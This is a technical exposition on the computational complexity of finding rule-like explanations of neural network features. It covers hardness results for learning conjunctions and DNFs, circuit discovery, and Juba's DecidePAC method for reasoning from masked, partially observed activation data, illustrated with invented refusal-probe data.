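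Other recent work uses a different kind of condition. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) splits conditional classification, a form of conditional learning, into two steps. The first produces a list of candidate classifiers, and the second chooses one along with its region of the data. Finding the region is the abduction task with "the classifier is right" as the query. An investigator could use it to find when a probe is reliable, for example.

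As the title indicates, the region in that work is a halfspace, the set of points where a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* also uses halfspaces. Its review of earlier work names only two improvements on the original method for k-DNFs with exceptions: the 2017 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues and the 2018 paper by Juba and colleagues.

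Halfspaces suit activations in one respect, since a linear probe is itself a halfspace, a weighted sum with a threshold. But a person cannot read a weighted sum over thousands of units as a rule. The guarantees for halfspaces also depend on assumptions about the data distribution that the k-DNF algorithms do not need, and nobody has established that a language model's activations satisfy those assumptions.

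## Why long conjunctions are hard to find even with full information

Elimination works because every term of an exception-free disjunction is also exception-free. If (W ∧ I) ∨ S never failed, then neither W ∧ I nor S would ever fail, so the algorithm can test each term separately.

A search cannot test the literals of a conjunction separately in this way. In the invented refusal data, W ∧ I is wrong on 5% of the prompts where it holds, but W alone is wrong on 69%. Suppose I holds on 300 prompts, and the model answers 230 of them because most requests for instructions concern cooking or software. Then I alone is wrong on 77% of them. A search that judged literals one at a time would reject both W and I, even though their conjunction is a good explanation.

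Answered prompts also provide less information about a conjunction. Elimination can delete every term that is true on such a prompt. An exception-free conjunction must contain at least one literal that is false on that prompt, but n literals are false on each prompt, and we can't tell from the prompt which of them belong to the conjunction.

Refused prompts don't reliably show which literals belong in the conjunction. In the ordinary PAC task, the label is true exactly when the target conjunction is true. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives a simple method for this task, which starts with the AND of all 2n literals and deletes every literal that is false in some positive example. In abduction, the query may be true for other reasons. A refused prompt about self-harm that mentions no weapon would make the method delete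 W, although W ∧ I is a good explanation of other refusals.

Long conjunctions are hard to find because nobody knows a fast way to search so many candidates, not for lack of data. There are 3^n conjunctions over n features, since each feature can appear plain, negated or not at all. For 1,000 features, that number has 478 digits. By the union bound used for elimination, (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/(με) examples are enough to reveal an error in every conjunction with plausibility at least μ and an error rate above ε. For 1,000 features and μ = ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 440,000 examples, compared with 550 million for 2-DNFs.

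### An algorithm for conjunctions would learn every DNF

Juba gives evidence that no fast method exists for finding long conjunctions by connecting the task to learning an unknown DNF whose terms can have any length. The learner sees examples labelled by the DNF and must return a rule, which need not be a DNF, that agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of new cases. Valiant raised this problem in 1984, and it is still open. For a DNF with s terms, the fastest method in Servedio's survey takes time 2^(n^(1/3) log s), ignoring further logarithmic factors in the exponent.

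By Juba's Theorem 5, if a polynomial-time algorithm can abduce conjunctions, even improperly, then DNFs are learnable in polynomial time. The proof uses a weak learner, which only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, for instance by 1 divided by a polynomial in n and s. Robert Schapire showed in 1990 that "boosting" can turn any weak learner into an accurate one. In the later AdaBoost algorithm, for example, the weak learner runs many times, each time with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and the final rule is a weighted vote of these rules. The weak learner has to succeed under each of these altered distributions, and an abduction algorithm can support this because its guarantee covers every distribution.

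Let φ be the unknown DNF, with s terms (at least three). The learner adds the label φ(x) to each example, uses "the label is 1" as the query, and leaves the label out of the alphabet. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If φ is true in more than 1/2 + 1/s of cases, or in fewer than 1/2 − 1/s, then always predicting the more common label is already good enough for a weak learner.
2. Otherwise φ is true with probability at least 1/2 − 1/s. Whenever φ is true, at least one of its s terms is true, so the probabilities of the terms add up to at least 1/2 − 1/s. Some term T therefore has probability at least (1/2 − 1/s)/s = 1/(2s) − 1/s².
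3. T is a conjunction, and φ is true whenever T is. T is therefore an exception-free explanation of the query, with plausibility at least μ = 1/(2s) − 1/s². Because such an explanation exists, the abduction algorithm, run with ε = 1/4, must return a rule h with Pr[φ | h] ≥ 3/4 and Pr[h] ≥ 1/p, where p is a polynomial in n and s.
4. The learner predicts 1 where h holds. Everywhere else, it predicts whichever label is more common there, which is right at least half the time. Its accuracy is at least ½(1 − Pr[h]) + ¾Pr[h] = ½ + ¼Pr[h] ≥ ½ + 1/(4p).
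5. This is a weak learner, and boosting turns it into an accurate one.

For a DNF with 100 terms, step 2 gives μ = 0.0049. If h's plausibility is about μ, the weak learner is right 50.12% of the time, which is far enough above chance for boosting.

The proof applies even to a weak abduction algorithm. The rule h may be wrong in a quarter of the cases where it holds, it may be far less plausible than T, and it need not be a conjunction. So if learning DNFs is intractable, relaxing the requirements on h in these ways doesn't make abduction tractable. Allowing exceptions doesn't help either, since an algorithm that tolerates exceptions must also handle the case where a perfect conjunction exists.

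The hardness result extends to any class of explanations that includes all conjunctions, because the algorithm must succeed whenever some member of the class is a good explanation. Halfspaces are one such class, since an AND of ten literals is true exactly when at least ten of them are true. This is one reason recent work on halfspaces makes assumptions about the data distribution. Juba concludes that the theorem "essentially settles" which natural forms of explanation are learnable, since most of them can either be written as k-DNFs or express conjunctions.

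### Why NP-hardness is not enough

The link to DNFs predates Juba's paper. Durgin and Juba (2018), in *Hardness of improper one-sided learning of conjunctions for all uniformly falsifiable CSPs*, credit it to Nader Bshouty and Lynn Burroughs, who in 2005 studied rules of thumb that make almost no false-positive errors. Such rules are typically used in spam filters, where losing a real email is worse than letting some spam through. Durgin and Juba prove that learning these rules is computationally equivalent to abduction when a perfect rule exists, so hardness results for one apply to the other.

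The earliest such result concerns proper learning, where the output must itself be a conjunction. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding the best error-free conjunction is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Bshouty and Burroughs noted that a theorem by Johan Håstad extends this to approximate solutions. For any constant γ > 0, it is NP-hard even to find an error-free conjunction that holds at least 1/n^(1−γ) times as often as the best one.

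This result doesn't apply to Juba's definition, which allows plausibility to fall by a factor of n or more. Proving that the improper version of the definition is NP-hard may not be feasible either. An improper learner can return any efficient rule, so a proof can't rely on the difficulty of writing the answer in a particular form. Durgin and Juba cite a 2008 result by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao that most simple reductions from NP-hard problems to improper learning would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The evidence of hardness therefore has to come from problems that seem hard on average over random inputs.

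### The random K-SAT assumption

A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of K literals over n variables. (This K is unrelated to the k in k-DNF.) In a random formula, each clause is an independent, uniform draw from all possible clauses. For K = 3, any fixed assignment of truth values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy all m clauses is 2^n · (7/8)^m. This number drops below 1 at about m = 5.2n, and with many more clauses almost every random formula is unsatisfiable.

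Proving that a given formula is unsatisfiable seems much harder. A refutation algorithm must answer "unsatisfiable" on almost all random formulas but never on a satisfiable one. This gets easier with more clauses, and the best known algorithms need roughly n^(K/2) clauses. In 2002 Uriel Feige assumed that for K = 3 no efficient algorithm succeeds with Cn clauses, for any constant C. In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz needed the stronger assumption that the required exponent grows without limit as K increases, so that for any d there is some K for which n^d clauses are too few. Their assumption allows the exponent to grow far more slowly than K/2.

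They offer three kinds of evidence for the assumption besides the lack of better algorithms. First, Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable K-SAT formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than a fraction 1 − 2^(−K) of the clauses. Random formulas with many clauses have this property, so the assumption extends his result from some formulas with the property to random ones. Second, resolution, a simple proof system, needs exponentially long proofs to refute random formulas with slightly fewer than n^(K/2) clauses. This rules out a large family of satisfiability algorithms whose runs amount to resolution proofs. Third, the Lasserre or sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general technique based on convex optimisation, also fails at this number of clauses, even when it adds nearly exponentially many constraints.

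Under this assumption, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n. Their main idea is to treat clauses as examples. They combine q clauses that share no variables into one large constraint, or bundle, and label it 0. They then replace about half of the bundles with random ones labelled 1. If some assignment satisfies the original formula, the rule "this assignment violates the bundle" gives the correct label 0 on every original bundle. The rule is also almost certainly right on a random bundle, because the assignment satisfies all q of its clauses with probability only (1 − 2^(−K))^q. For K = 3 and q = 200, this is about 3 in a trillion. A bundle is violated when at least one of its clauses is, so the rule is a DNF with q terms, one per clause.

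But if the original formula is random, the original and fresh bundles look alike and the labels are random. A DNF learner that predicted the labels well would show that the formula was not random, so the learner would be a refutation algorithm.

### Turning constraints directly into explanations

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz need bundles of constraints because a DNF learner has to label nearly every example correctly. An explanation can miss most of the positive examples, so Durgin and Juba could use single constraints and prove hardness for conjunctions without going through DNFs.

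Durgin and Juba's constraints are also more general than ORs. Each constraint applies a fixed test P to K literals on different variables, and P must fail when all the literals are false, when all are true, or in both cases. An OR fails when all are false, and "not all equal" fails in both cases. A test with a random truth table qualifies with probability 3/4. Assumption 3 states the all-true condition as P(1, …, 1) = 1, but this is a misprint. The argument requires P(1, …, 1) = 0, which is what they write when they discuss that case in the proof.

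Take a test that fails when all its literals are false. The reduction has three steps:

1. Label every given constraint 0.
2. With probability 1/2, independently for each one, replace the constraint with a fresh random constraint labelled 1.
3. Describe each constraint by 2n features, two for each variable: "x_i does not occur in it" and "¬x_i does not occur in it".

Suppose an assignment x\* satisfies all the given constraints. Let h\* be the conjunction that is true of a constraint when the constraint contains none of the literals true under x\*. It contains one feature for each of the n variables, so it has n literals. For three variables and x\* = (1, 1, 0), h\* is "x₁ does not occur, and x₂ does not occur, and ¬x₃ does not occur". It is false of the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, which contains x₁, and true of ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, which contains none of the three literals.

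Whenever h\* holds, every literal in the constraint is false under x\*, so the test fails and x\* violates the constraint. But x\* satisfies all the original constraints, so h\* can hold only for fresh ones. Those all have label 1, so h\* is an explanation without exceptions. All K literals in a fresh constraint are false with probability 2^(−K), and about half the examples are fresh, so the plausibility of h\* is around 2^(−(K+1)), or 6% for K = 3. Durgin and Juba call such a sample explainable.

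If the given constraints are random, they have the same distribution as the fresh ones. The labels are then fair coin tosses, independent of the features, and the sample is "scattered". No rule can predict the labels of new examples, but the proof must also show that the algorithm is unlikely to find a rule that fits the existing sample by luck. An efficient algorithm reads and writes a limited number of bits, B, so it can return at most 2^B different rules. Durgin and Juba make the sample so large that any sufficiently plausible rule holds on far more than B examples. For any one rule, the chance that at least three-quarters of those examples have label 1 is so small that, by the union bound, almost certainly none of the 2^B rules achieves this.

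We can therefore tell satisfiable constraints from random ones by running the abduction algorithm and checking the returned rule on the sample. If the rule is plausible and has an error rate below 1/4, the constraints were satisfiable; otherwise they were random. Durgin and Juba conclude that an efficient algorithm for conjunctions would solve this problem for every test in their class, given enough constraints. So finding conjunctions is intractable if the problem is hard for even one suitable family of tests. K-SAT is one such family, so their result is stronger because it needs a weaker assumption than the hardness of random K-SAT.

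### What the results leave open

All the results for improper learning depend on unproven assumptions, and there is some reason to be cautious about them. Daniely, Nati Linial and Shalev-Shwartz first used this approach with a much broader assumption about random constraints, and in 2015 Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer showed that assumption was false.

The results also imply only that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every distribution, so a language model's activations could still be an easy case. Sparsity alone wouldn't make them easy, because the hard examples can be sparse too. If the features in Durgin and Juba's reduction are negated, so that they record which literals occur, each example has exactly K active features out of 2n, which is sparser than the activations of most sparse autoencoders.

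Nothing in these results prevents an investigator from finding short conjunctions. For a fixed k, a program can test all terms with at most k literals, at a cost of order n^k, and elimination does just this. With 1,000 features and a computer that tests a billion terms per second, the numbers are:

| Literals in the term | Possible terms | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 million | 2 milliseconds |
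| 3 | 1.3 billion | 1.3 seconds |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 3 days |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 9 billion years |

A search can often skip most of these terms. Each part of an AND holds at least as often as the whole, so once W ∧ I falls below the required plausibility, every longer term that contains it does too. Heuristics can also do well without any guarantee, as Anchors did on the loan classifier. But when a heuristic finds no long conjunction, the investigator can't conclude that none exists.

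How much an investigator loses by missing long conjunctions depends on what the plausible ones look like. If every feature were an independent coin toss, an AND of L literals would hold with probability 2^(−L), and a plausibility of 5% would allow at most four literals. Long conjunctions can hold that often only if their literals are strongly correlated or almost always true. For example, if features are independent and each is active on 1% of prompts, the condition "none of these 298 features is active" holds on 5% of prompts. The hard conjunction in Durgin and Juba's reduction is also a long list of things that do not occur, which few people would call a readable explanation. The more serious loss is conjunctions of perhaps six to ten correlated features, which a person could read but enumeration may not reach.

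Masking cannot make the task easier in general. An algorithm that learns from partial examples under every masking process must also work under one that hides nothing, so all these hardness results also apply to partial examples.

### The assumptions in 2026, and easier settings

Nobody appears to have refuted the random K-SAT assumption. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (September 2026) still relies on it for the hardness of learning DNFs, and uses a stronger form in which refutation stays hard even for randomised algorithms that receive a helpful but untrusted proof. It calls this form plausible and says that refuting it "would be a breakthrough in SAT algorithms". Feige's assumption about 3-SAT also remains a conjecture in *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026), which cites strong limits on what sum-of-squares methods can refute.

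The same conclusion also follows from a different assumption, that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), following work by Daniely and Gal Vardi, shows that if such generators exist with enough stretch, then for every polynomial limit on the number of examples, there is a family of DNFs with a constant number of terms that no polynomial-time learner can learn within that limit. By Juba's argument, this also makes conjunctive explanations intractable. The two assumptions are not entirely independent, since each output bit of a local generator is in effect a constraint on the input string.

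DNFs are easier to learn under restricted conditions. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) reports efficient classical algorithms for uniform or nearly uniform distributions when the learner can make membership queries, that is, choose an input and get its label. For learning from random examples alone, the survey mentions an efficient algorithm only for smoothed product distributions, in which the features are independent and their probabilities include small random changes. Activation features are usually far from independent. Juba's reduction also works in only one direction, so an algorithm that learns DNFs under some distribution doesn't automatically find conjunctive explanations there.

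Membership queries also help under arbitrary distributions. Servedio gives the example of a function that depends on only k of its n features. Nobody knows how to learn such functions from random examples substantially faster than by trying every set of k features. A learner that can make queries can find the relevant features by binary search, in time polynomial in n and 2^k. An investigator studying a neural network can choose the prompts, but a membership query would require editing the activations to set the internal features to any desired combination. Many of these combinations may never arise from a real prompt.

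### When the network's weights are known

The learner in these results sees only examples. Related problems remain hard even for an investigator who can also read the network's weights. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network that also forms part of every transformer, and assumes that the whole network is given. It defines a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it produces the network's output on that input when all other neurons are removed.

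Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and Adolfi and colleagues rule out all five kinds of efficient approximation they considered. These results rely only on standard assumptions from complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP, and not on assumptions about random formulas.

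A circuit is part of the mechanism, though, while a conjunction is a condition on the features' values. The closest counterpart to a conjunctive explanation is what Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the network's output whatever the other inputs are. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, whereas an abductive explanation only has to be reliable on the distribution that produced the data, so neither hardness result implies the other.

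Given a known network and two sets of inputs, it is easy to find the neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in the first set and stays below it on every input in the second. Each neuron can be tested separately, so one pass over the neurons is enough. Finding disjunctions is easy for the same reason. The neurons of a small sufficient circuit, like the literals of a conjunction, have to work together, so testing each one separately is not enough to find them.

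Adolfi and colleagues also identify a weaker goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which can be found in polynomial time. Such a circuit reproduces the output on the given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output, but it may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. They suggest that an existing method for automated circuit discovery, which deletes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small, is well suited to finding these circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. In their view, this helps explain why the circuits researchers report are often larger than necessary and sometimes fail on inputs outside the test set. They acknowledge that trained networks could have internal structure that makes the hard problems easier, but they think the evidence so far is against this.

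## What can be inferred from an example with masked features

Elimination and the covering algorithms require the truth value of each term on each prompt. If the record of a prompt leaves out feature I, an investigator can't tell whether W ∧ I was true on that prompt unless the rest of the record determines it. Juba and colleagues extended the abduction task to incomplete records, and their method depends on drawing safe conclusions from each record.

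### Partial examples and masking processes

A partial example gives each feature the value 1, 0 or \*, where \* means that the value is masked. The distribution D produces a complete example x, as before, and a masking process M then replaces some of the values in x with \*. If the complete record of a prompt is W = 1, I = 1, S = 0, F = 0, the investigator might see W = 1, I = \*, S = 0, F = \*.

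M can be random, and which values it hides can depend on every value in x, including the hidden ones. But it can't change a value, so wherever the partial example has a 0 or a 1, x has the same value. M(D) is the resulting distribution of partial examples.

Loizos Michael's *Learning from Partial Observations* proposed masking processes as a model of how data loses information. He showed that hypotheses need only agree with the observed values to recover hidden values to a certain accuracy. Juba's papers take their definition from Michael's later article *Partial observability and learnability* (2010). Juba and colleagues describe the model as essentially a variant of one Donald Rubin published in 1976.

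### How a network's features could come to be masked

The papers on masking are about ordinary data. In Juba and colleagues' example, a lecturer has more than 300 students and doesn't take attendance. But someone studying a neural network can in principle compute every activation, so masking there is mostly due to limited resources or deliberate choice.

The simplest reason for features to be masked is limited storage. A model with 40 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer for each token produces about 330 kilobytes per token, so a million prompts of 500 tokens would fill about 160 terabytes. An investigator may therefore save only a few layers, or combine two older logs that saved different ones. Every feature from an unsaved layer is then masked.

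Probes can also produce masked values. Suppose the weapon probe outputs a score between 0 and 1. The investigator could set W = 1 for scores above 0.8, W = 0 for scores below 0.2, and W = \* for scores in between, so that W is masked on borderline prompts. If W comes from human labels instead, it is masked on every prompt that nobody has labelled.

When a sparse autoencoder feature has no label, the investigator knows its value but not what the feature means, so it is not masked. It can stay in the data and support inferences about other features, even if the investigator leaves it out of the alphabet.

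The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct doesn't fit the model neatly either, because it has no feature whose value could be masked. An investigator who worries that the autoencoder missed something could record all inactive features on badly reconstructed tokens as \* instead of 0. This is a modelling choice, and it helps only if the recorded 1s are right, because the theory covers missing values but not wrong ones.

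### Plugging in the observed values

We evaluate a formula on a partial example by replacing each observed feature with its value and simplifying. The result is the restriction of the formula to that example. The following rules apply when y is masked, whether or not x is.

| x | y | ¬x | x ∧ y | x ∨ y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \* | 0 | y | 1 |
| 0 | \* | 1 | 0 | y |
| \* | \* | ¬x | x ∧ y | x ∨ y |

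A formula is witnessed if it simplifies all the way to 1 or 0. For the explanation (W ∧ I) ∨ S from the invented refusal data, five partial examples give:

| W | I | S | What remains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | \* | 1 | witnessed true |
| \* | \* | 1 | 1 | witnessed true |
| 0 | \* | 0 | 0 | witnessed false |
| 1 | \* | 0 | I | not witnessed |
| 1 | \* | \* | I ∨ S | not witnessed |

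*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) defines the same operation for weighted sums with a threshold, the form of a linear probe. Such a condition is witnessed true if the sum reaches the threshold even when every masked feature takes its least favourable value. If the condition is 2A + B − C ≥ 1 and only A = 1 is known, the least favourable case is B = 0 and C = 1. The sum is then 1, so the condition is witnessed true.

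### Why simple evaluation is the practical choice

Simplification handles each connective once, so it takes time proportional to the length of the formula. However, it can leave a formula unresolved even when the masked features don't affect its value. For example, on a prompt where I = 1 and W is masked, simplification reduces (W ∧ I) ∨ (¬W ∧ I) to W ∨ ¬W but no further, although the formula is true for either value of W.

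Under full evaluation, a formula counts as true whenever every way of filling in the masked values makes it true. Michael originally used this notion, which is arguably the most natural one, but it is intractable even for 3-DNFs. A 3-DNF is false when all its terms are false, and a term of three literals is false when at least one of its literals is false. Deciding whether some completion makes the formula false is therefore the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. With 50 masked features there are about 10^15 completions, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 13 days. With 100 masked features it would take tens of trillions of years.

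The difficulty goes away for shorter terms, because the same argument turns a 2-DNF into a 2-SAT problem, which has a fast algorithm. For a single term that doesn't contain both a feature and its negation, simple and full evaluation always agree.

Juba shows that, in general, an efficient learning algorithm can't use full evaluation, even if it never explicitly computes it. Suppose an efficient algorithm could certify every formula that full evaluation makes true often enough. We could then run it on a sample consisting of copies of one partial example and read off the full evaluation from its answer, so the algorithm would solve a problem that is intractable.

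### Background rules

An investigator often knows facts about the features that no single record contains. Suppose one unit has two thresholds in the data, with U1 for "above 1" and U3 for "above 3". The rule "if U3 then U1" is then true by definition. Or suppose a feature B stands for "the prompt asks how to build a bomb", and the investigator adds the rules "if B then W" and "if B then I". The set of all these background rules is the knowledge base, KB.

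A formula is provable on a partial example if we can derive its restriction from the restrictions of the background rules. Three prompts show how this differs from being witnessed and from being true:

- The record has W = 1 and I = 1, so W ∧ I is witnessed true.
- W and I are both masked, but B = 1, so W ∧ I is provable from the two rules about B.
- All three features are masked, but the prompt does in fact mention a weapon and ask for instructions. W ∧ I is true and not provable.

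Anything witnessed true is provable, and anything provable is true as long as the background rules are.

"Derive" has to refer to a particular proof system, which is a fixed list of permitted steps. In resolution, for example, every line is an OR of literals, and the main step goes from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x to A ∨ B. The theory requires the system to be restriction-closed, meaning that if we plug the observed values into every line of a valid proof, the result must still be a valid proof. Resolution meets this requirement. If x is masked, the step still applies. If x = 1, the second premise becomes B, and A ∨ B follows because resolution also allows us to add literals to a line. If x = 0, the first premise becomes A, and A ∨ B follows in the same way.

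Most common proof systems are restriction-closed, including resolution, cutting planes (which derives new inequalities from old ones) and polynomial calculus (which does the same with equations). Juba and Chakraborty note in *Lecture 19* (2015) that chaining is also restriction-closed. Chaining repeatedly looks for a rule whose condition is already established and adds its conclusion as a new fact.

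Searching for proofs is intractable in general, so the investigator must also limit the complexity of proofs, and the limited set must again be restriction-closed. One option is to allow only resolution proofs that derive a line again each time they use it and never keep more than s lines in memory. Juba gives an algorithm that searches for such proofs in time on the order of the size of the knowledge base times n^(2(s−1)). With n = 1,000 features, the second factor is a million for s = 2 and a trillion for s = 3.

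Another option works directly with k-DNFs of at most w terms. Its bound is polynomial, but even for k = w = 2 it grows as the 17th power of the number of features, so it is impractical here. The realistic choices for activations are chaining and very small resolution proofs. Juba also suggests using an existing SAT solver, which would fix the observed values and search for a way to satisfy the rules while making the claim false. The solver could reuse results from one example on the next.

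### A background rule for sparse autoencoders

Some sparse autoencoders keep only the K largest entries in their wide layer and set the rest to zero. This gives a background rule that holds by construction for every token:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ K.

Suppose n = 16,000 and K = 32, and the log for some token lists only 32 active features. Strictly speaking, the other 15,968 features are masked. Substituting 1 for each listed feature turns the rule that at most K features are active into "the sum of the masked features is at most 0". No feature can be negative, so every masked feature is provably 0, even though none of these zeros is witnessed. Cutting planes proves this for a masked feature xⱼ by adding the inequality xᵢ ≥ 0 for every other masked feature, which leaves −xⱼ ≥ 0. Chaining proves it in one step from the rule "if at least K other features are active, xⱼ is not".

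People normally read a missing entry in a sparse file as zero. Since at most K features can be active, that reading is justified when the log contains K active features. If K is 32 and the log contains only 31, at most one masked feature is active, and we can't tell whether any particular one is. But a term such as A ∧ B must be false if A and B are both masked, since they can't both be active.

The inference is also fragile if the log loses entries at random. If each active feature has a 1% chance of being missing, independently of the others, the log contains all 32 for 72% of tokens. With a 10% chance, that falls to 3%.

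The rule applies to single tokens. If the investigator pools features over a 500-token prompt, up to 16,000 features can be active somewhere in the prompt, and the investigator can infer nothing from the rule.

### Testing a claim on partial examples

Juba's DecidePAC algorithm uses these proofs to test whether a claim φ is usually true, given a sample of partial examples. The investigator chooses a tolerance ε, a margin γ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then does the following:

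1. It draws m = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) partial examples.
2. For each one, it plugs the observed values into φ and the background rules, and searches for a proof of what remains of φ.
3. It counts the examples where it finds no proof.
4. It rejects φ if the count exceeds εm, and otherwise accepts it.

If the background rules are true and φ is false in at least a fraction ε + γ of complete examples, the algorithm rejects φ with probability at least 1 − δ. If φ can be proved from the background rules and further formulas ψ₁, ψ₂, …, all of which are witnessed true at once in at least a fraction 1 − ε + γ of partial examples, the algorithm accepts φ with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee doesn't cover cases that meet neither condition, such as when φ is true often enough but lacks a suitable proof, and there the algorithm may accept or reject φ.

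The first half holds because a sound proof can't derive a false statement from true ones. If the background rules are true and φ is false in a complete example, then φ can't be proved from the rules and the observed values, whatever the mask hides. Every such example adds to the count, and in a sample of this size the count is very unlikely to stay below εm.

The second half uses restriction-closure. We start with the proof of φ from the background rules and the ψs, and plug in the values from an example where all the ψs are witnessed true. Each ψ becomes 1, which leaves a proof of the restricted φ from the restricted background rules alone. The search will find this proof.

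The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of features. For γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, it is about 3,700, which is far fewer than elimination needs, as with any test of one fixed claim. Juba and colleagues also give a version with a relative margin, which suits small error rates better. To tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%, the original version needs about 60,000 examples and the relative version about 3,600.

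### Rules that nobody wrote down

The formulas ψ₁, ψ₂, … in the guarantee only need to exist and be witnessed often in the data. They are not part of the input, and DecidePAC never lists them, searches for them or estimates how often they hold. Juba calls this implicit learning.

His example is an aviary. We know that its birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we see that most of the birds don't eat fish. For each of those birds, we can prove from the two rules that it isn't a penguin and therefore flies, although nobody recorded whether it flies.

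The same thing can happen with a regularity that links two features. Suppose a log contains U3 but not U1, and the investigator wants to test the claim "if S then U1", meaning that the unit is above 1 on prompts that mention self-harm. Suppose also that the unit is above 3 on nearly all of these prompts, but nobody has noticed. In invented data for 1,000 prompts, the log shows S = 0 on 930, so the claim is true for those. On 45 of the other 70, it shows U3 = 1, and the background rule proves U1. The algorithm finds no proof for the remaining 25, or 2.5% of all prompts, so with ε = 3% it accepts the claim. It can do so because of the unnoticed regularity "if S then U3", which it never formulated.

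The tolerance also has to be small compared with how often the claim's condition holds. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and in this example S is false on 95% of prompts. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin γ is 3.9%, so if the claim is accepted, the investigator can conclude that it fails on fewer than 6.9% of all prompts. But S holds on only 5% of them, so U1 might never be true when S is. Even with 100,000 prompts the bound is 3.4%, which still allows the claim to fail on two-thirds of the prompts about self-harm. This is why the abduction algorithm built on DecidePAC compares the number of errors with μ times ε.

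Learning explicit rules that have exceptions is notoriously hard. For conjunctions, an efficient method would also solve the DNF learning problem that made long conjunctive explanations look intractable. DecidePAC avoids this difficulty because it returns only a verdict and doesn't write the rules down. The method also tolerates occasional counterexamples, as Juba stresses in *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning*, the later paper that he and his colleagues cite for it.

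This is a drawback for someone who wants to understand a network, because they learn that the data supports a claim but not which regularities support it, and the proof may differ from one example to the next. Juba left open whether the algorithm could be extended to produce one explicit proof for the whole sample.

### Why the mask can be arbitrary

Both halves of the guarantee hold no matter how values are masked. This matters for activations because realistic masks depend on the values. A probe that abstains on borderline prompts leaves those values masked, and a sparse file omits exactly the zeros. Every recorded value in such a file is 1, so estimating how often a feature is active from its recorded values alone would give 100%. DecidePAC instead treats a masked value as unknown and uses only what it can prove within that example.

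When a mask hides many features, the algorithm can prove little, so it tends to reject true claims. Juba suggests that if masks were independent of the examples, one might be able to guess hidden values from other records, which is not possible in general.

*Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (2019) measures how much a mask conceals by a number η, which is roughly the chance that, when a hypothesis is wrong about an example, the error will be detectable from the observed features. If η is 1, nothing relevant is hidden. If a formula mentions only features that are never observed, η is 0 and nobody can learn whether it holds. For values in between, learning is often still possible but needs more data. If a mask hides each feature independently with probability ½, all k features in a formula are visible in only 1/2^k of the examples, which is one in four for k = 2 and about one in a thousand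 for k = 10. Proof systems that keep each line short therefore reduce the effect of masking.

### When a background rule is false

DecidePAC tests the unwritten rules against the data, because they help only on examples whose observed values witness them. It doesn't test the background rules. Its guarantee covers the statement "if the background rules hold, then φ", so an example where a background rule fails can't count against φ.

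If φ follows from several premises, its error rate is at most the sum of theirs, and Juba proves that no better bound is possible without knowing more about the distribution. Suppose DecidePAC shows that "if the background rules hold, then φ" fails on at most 3.4% of prompts, and at least one background rule fails on 2% of prompts. Then φ may fail on up to 5.4%. Rules with rare exceptions can therefore still be useful. Juba argues this for the assumption in automated planning that nothing changes unless an action changes it.

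The investigator may not know that a background rule fails. For example, a rule may limit each token to K active features, but some sparse autoencoders fix the number of active features only on average over a batch of tokens, so a single token can have more than K. Suppose K = 32 and a token has 40 active features. If the log lists 33 or more of them, it contradicts the rule. In resolution and similar systems, everything follows from a contradiction, so φ passes on this token regardless of its content. The investigator can detect this by counting the examples whose observed values contradict a background rule. But if the log lists exactly 32 of the 40, the rule wrongly implies that the other eight are off, and the investigator can't detect the mistake from the log.

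Some rules, such as "if U3 then U1", hold by definition. A rule like "if B then W" can fail, because B and W may come from separate probes, which need not agree. Before relying on such a rule, an investigator can record both features on a few thousand prompts and measure how often it fails.

### Extensions to numbers and to general rules

*Implicitly learning to reason in first order logic* later extended implicit learning from true-or-false features to statements about all objects in a domain, which may be infinite. An investigator could use such statements to express rules that apply to every token.

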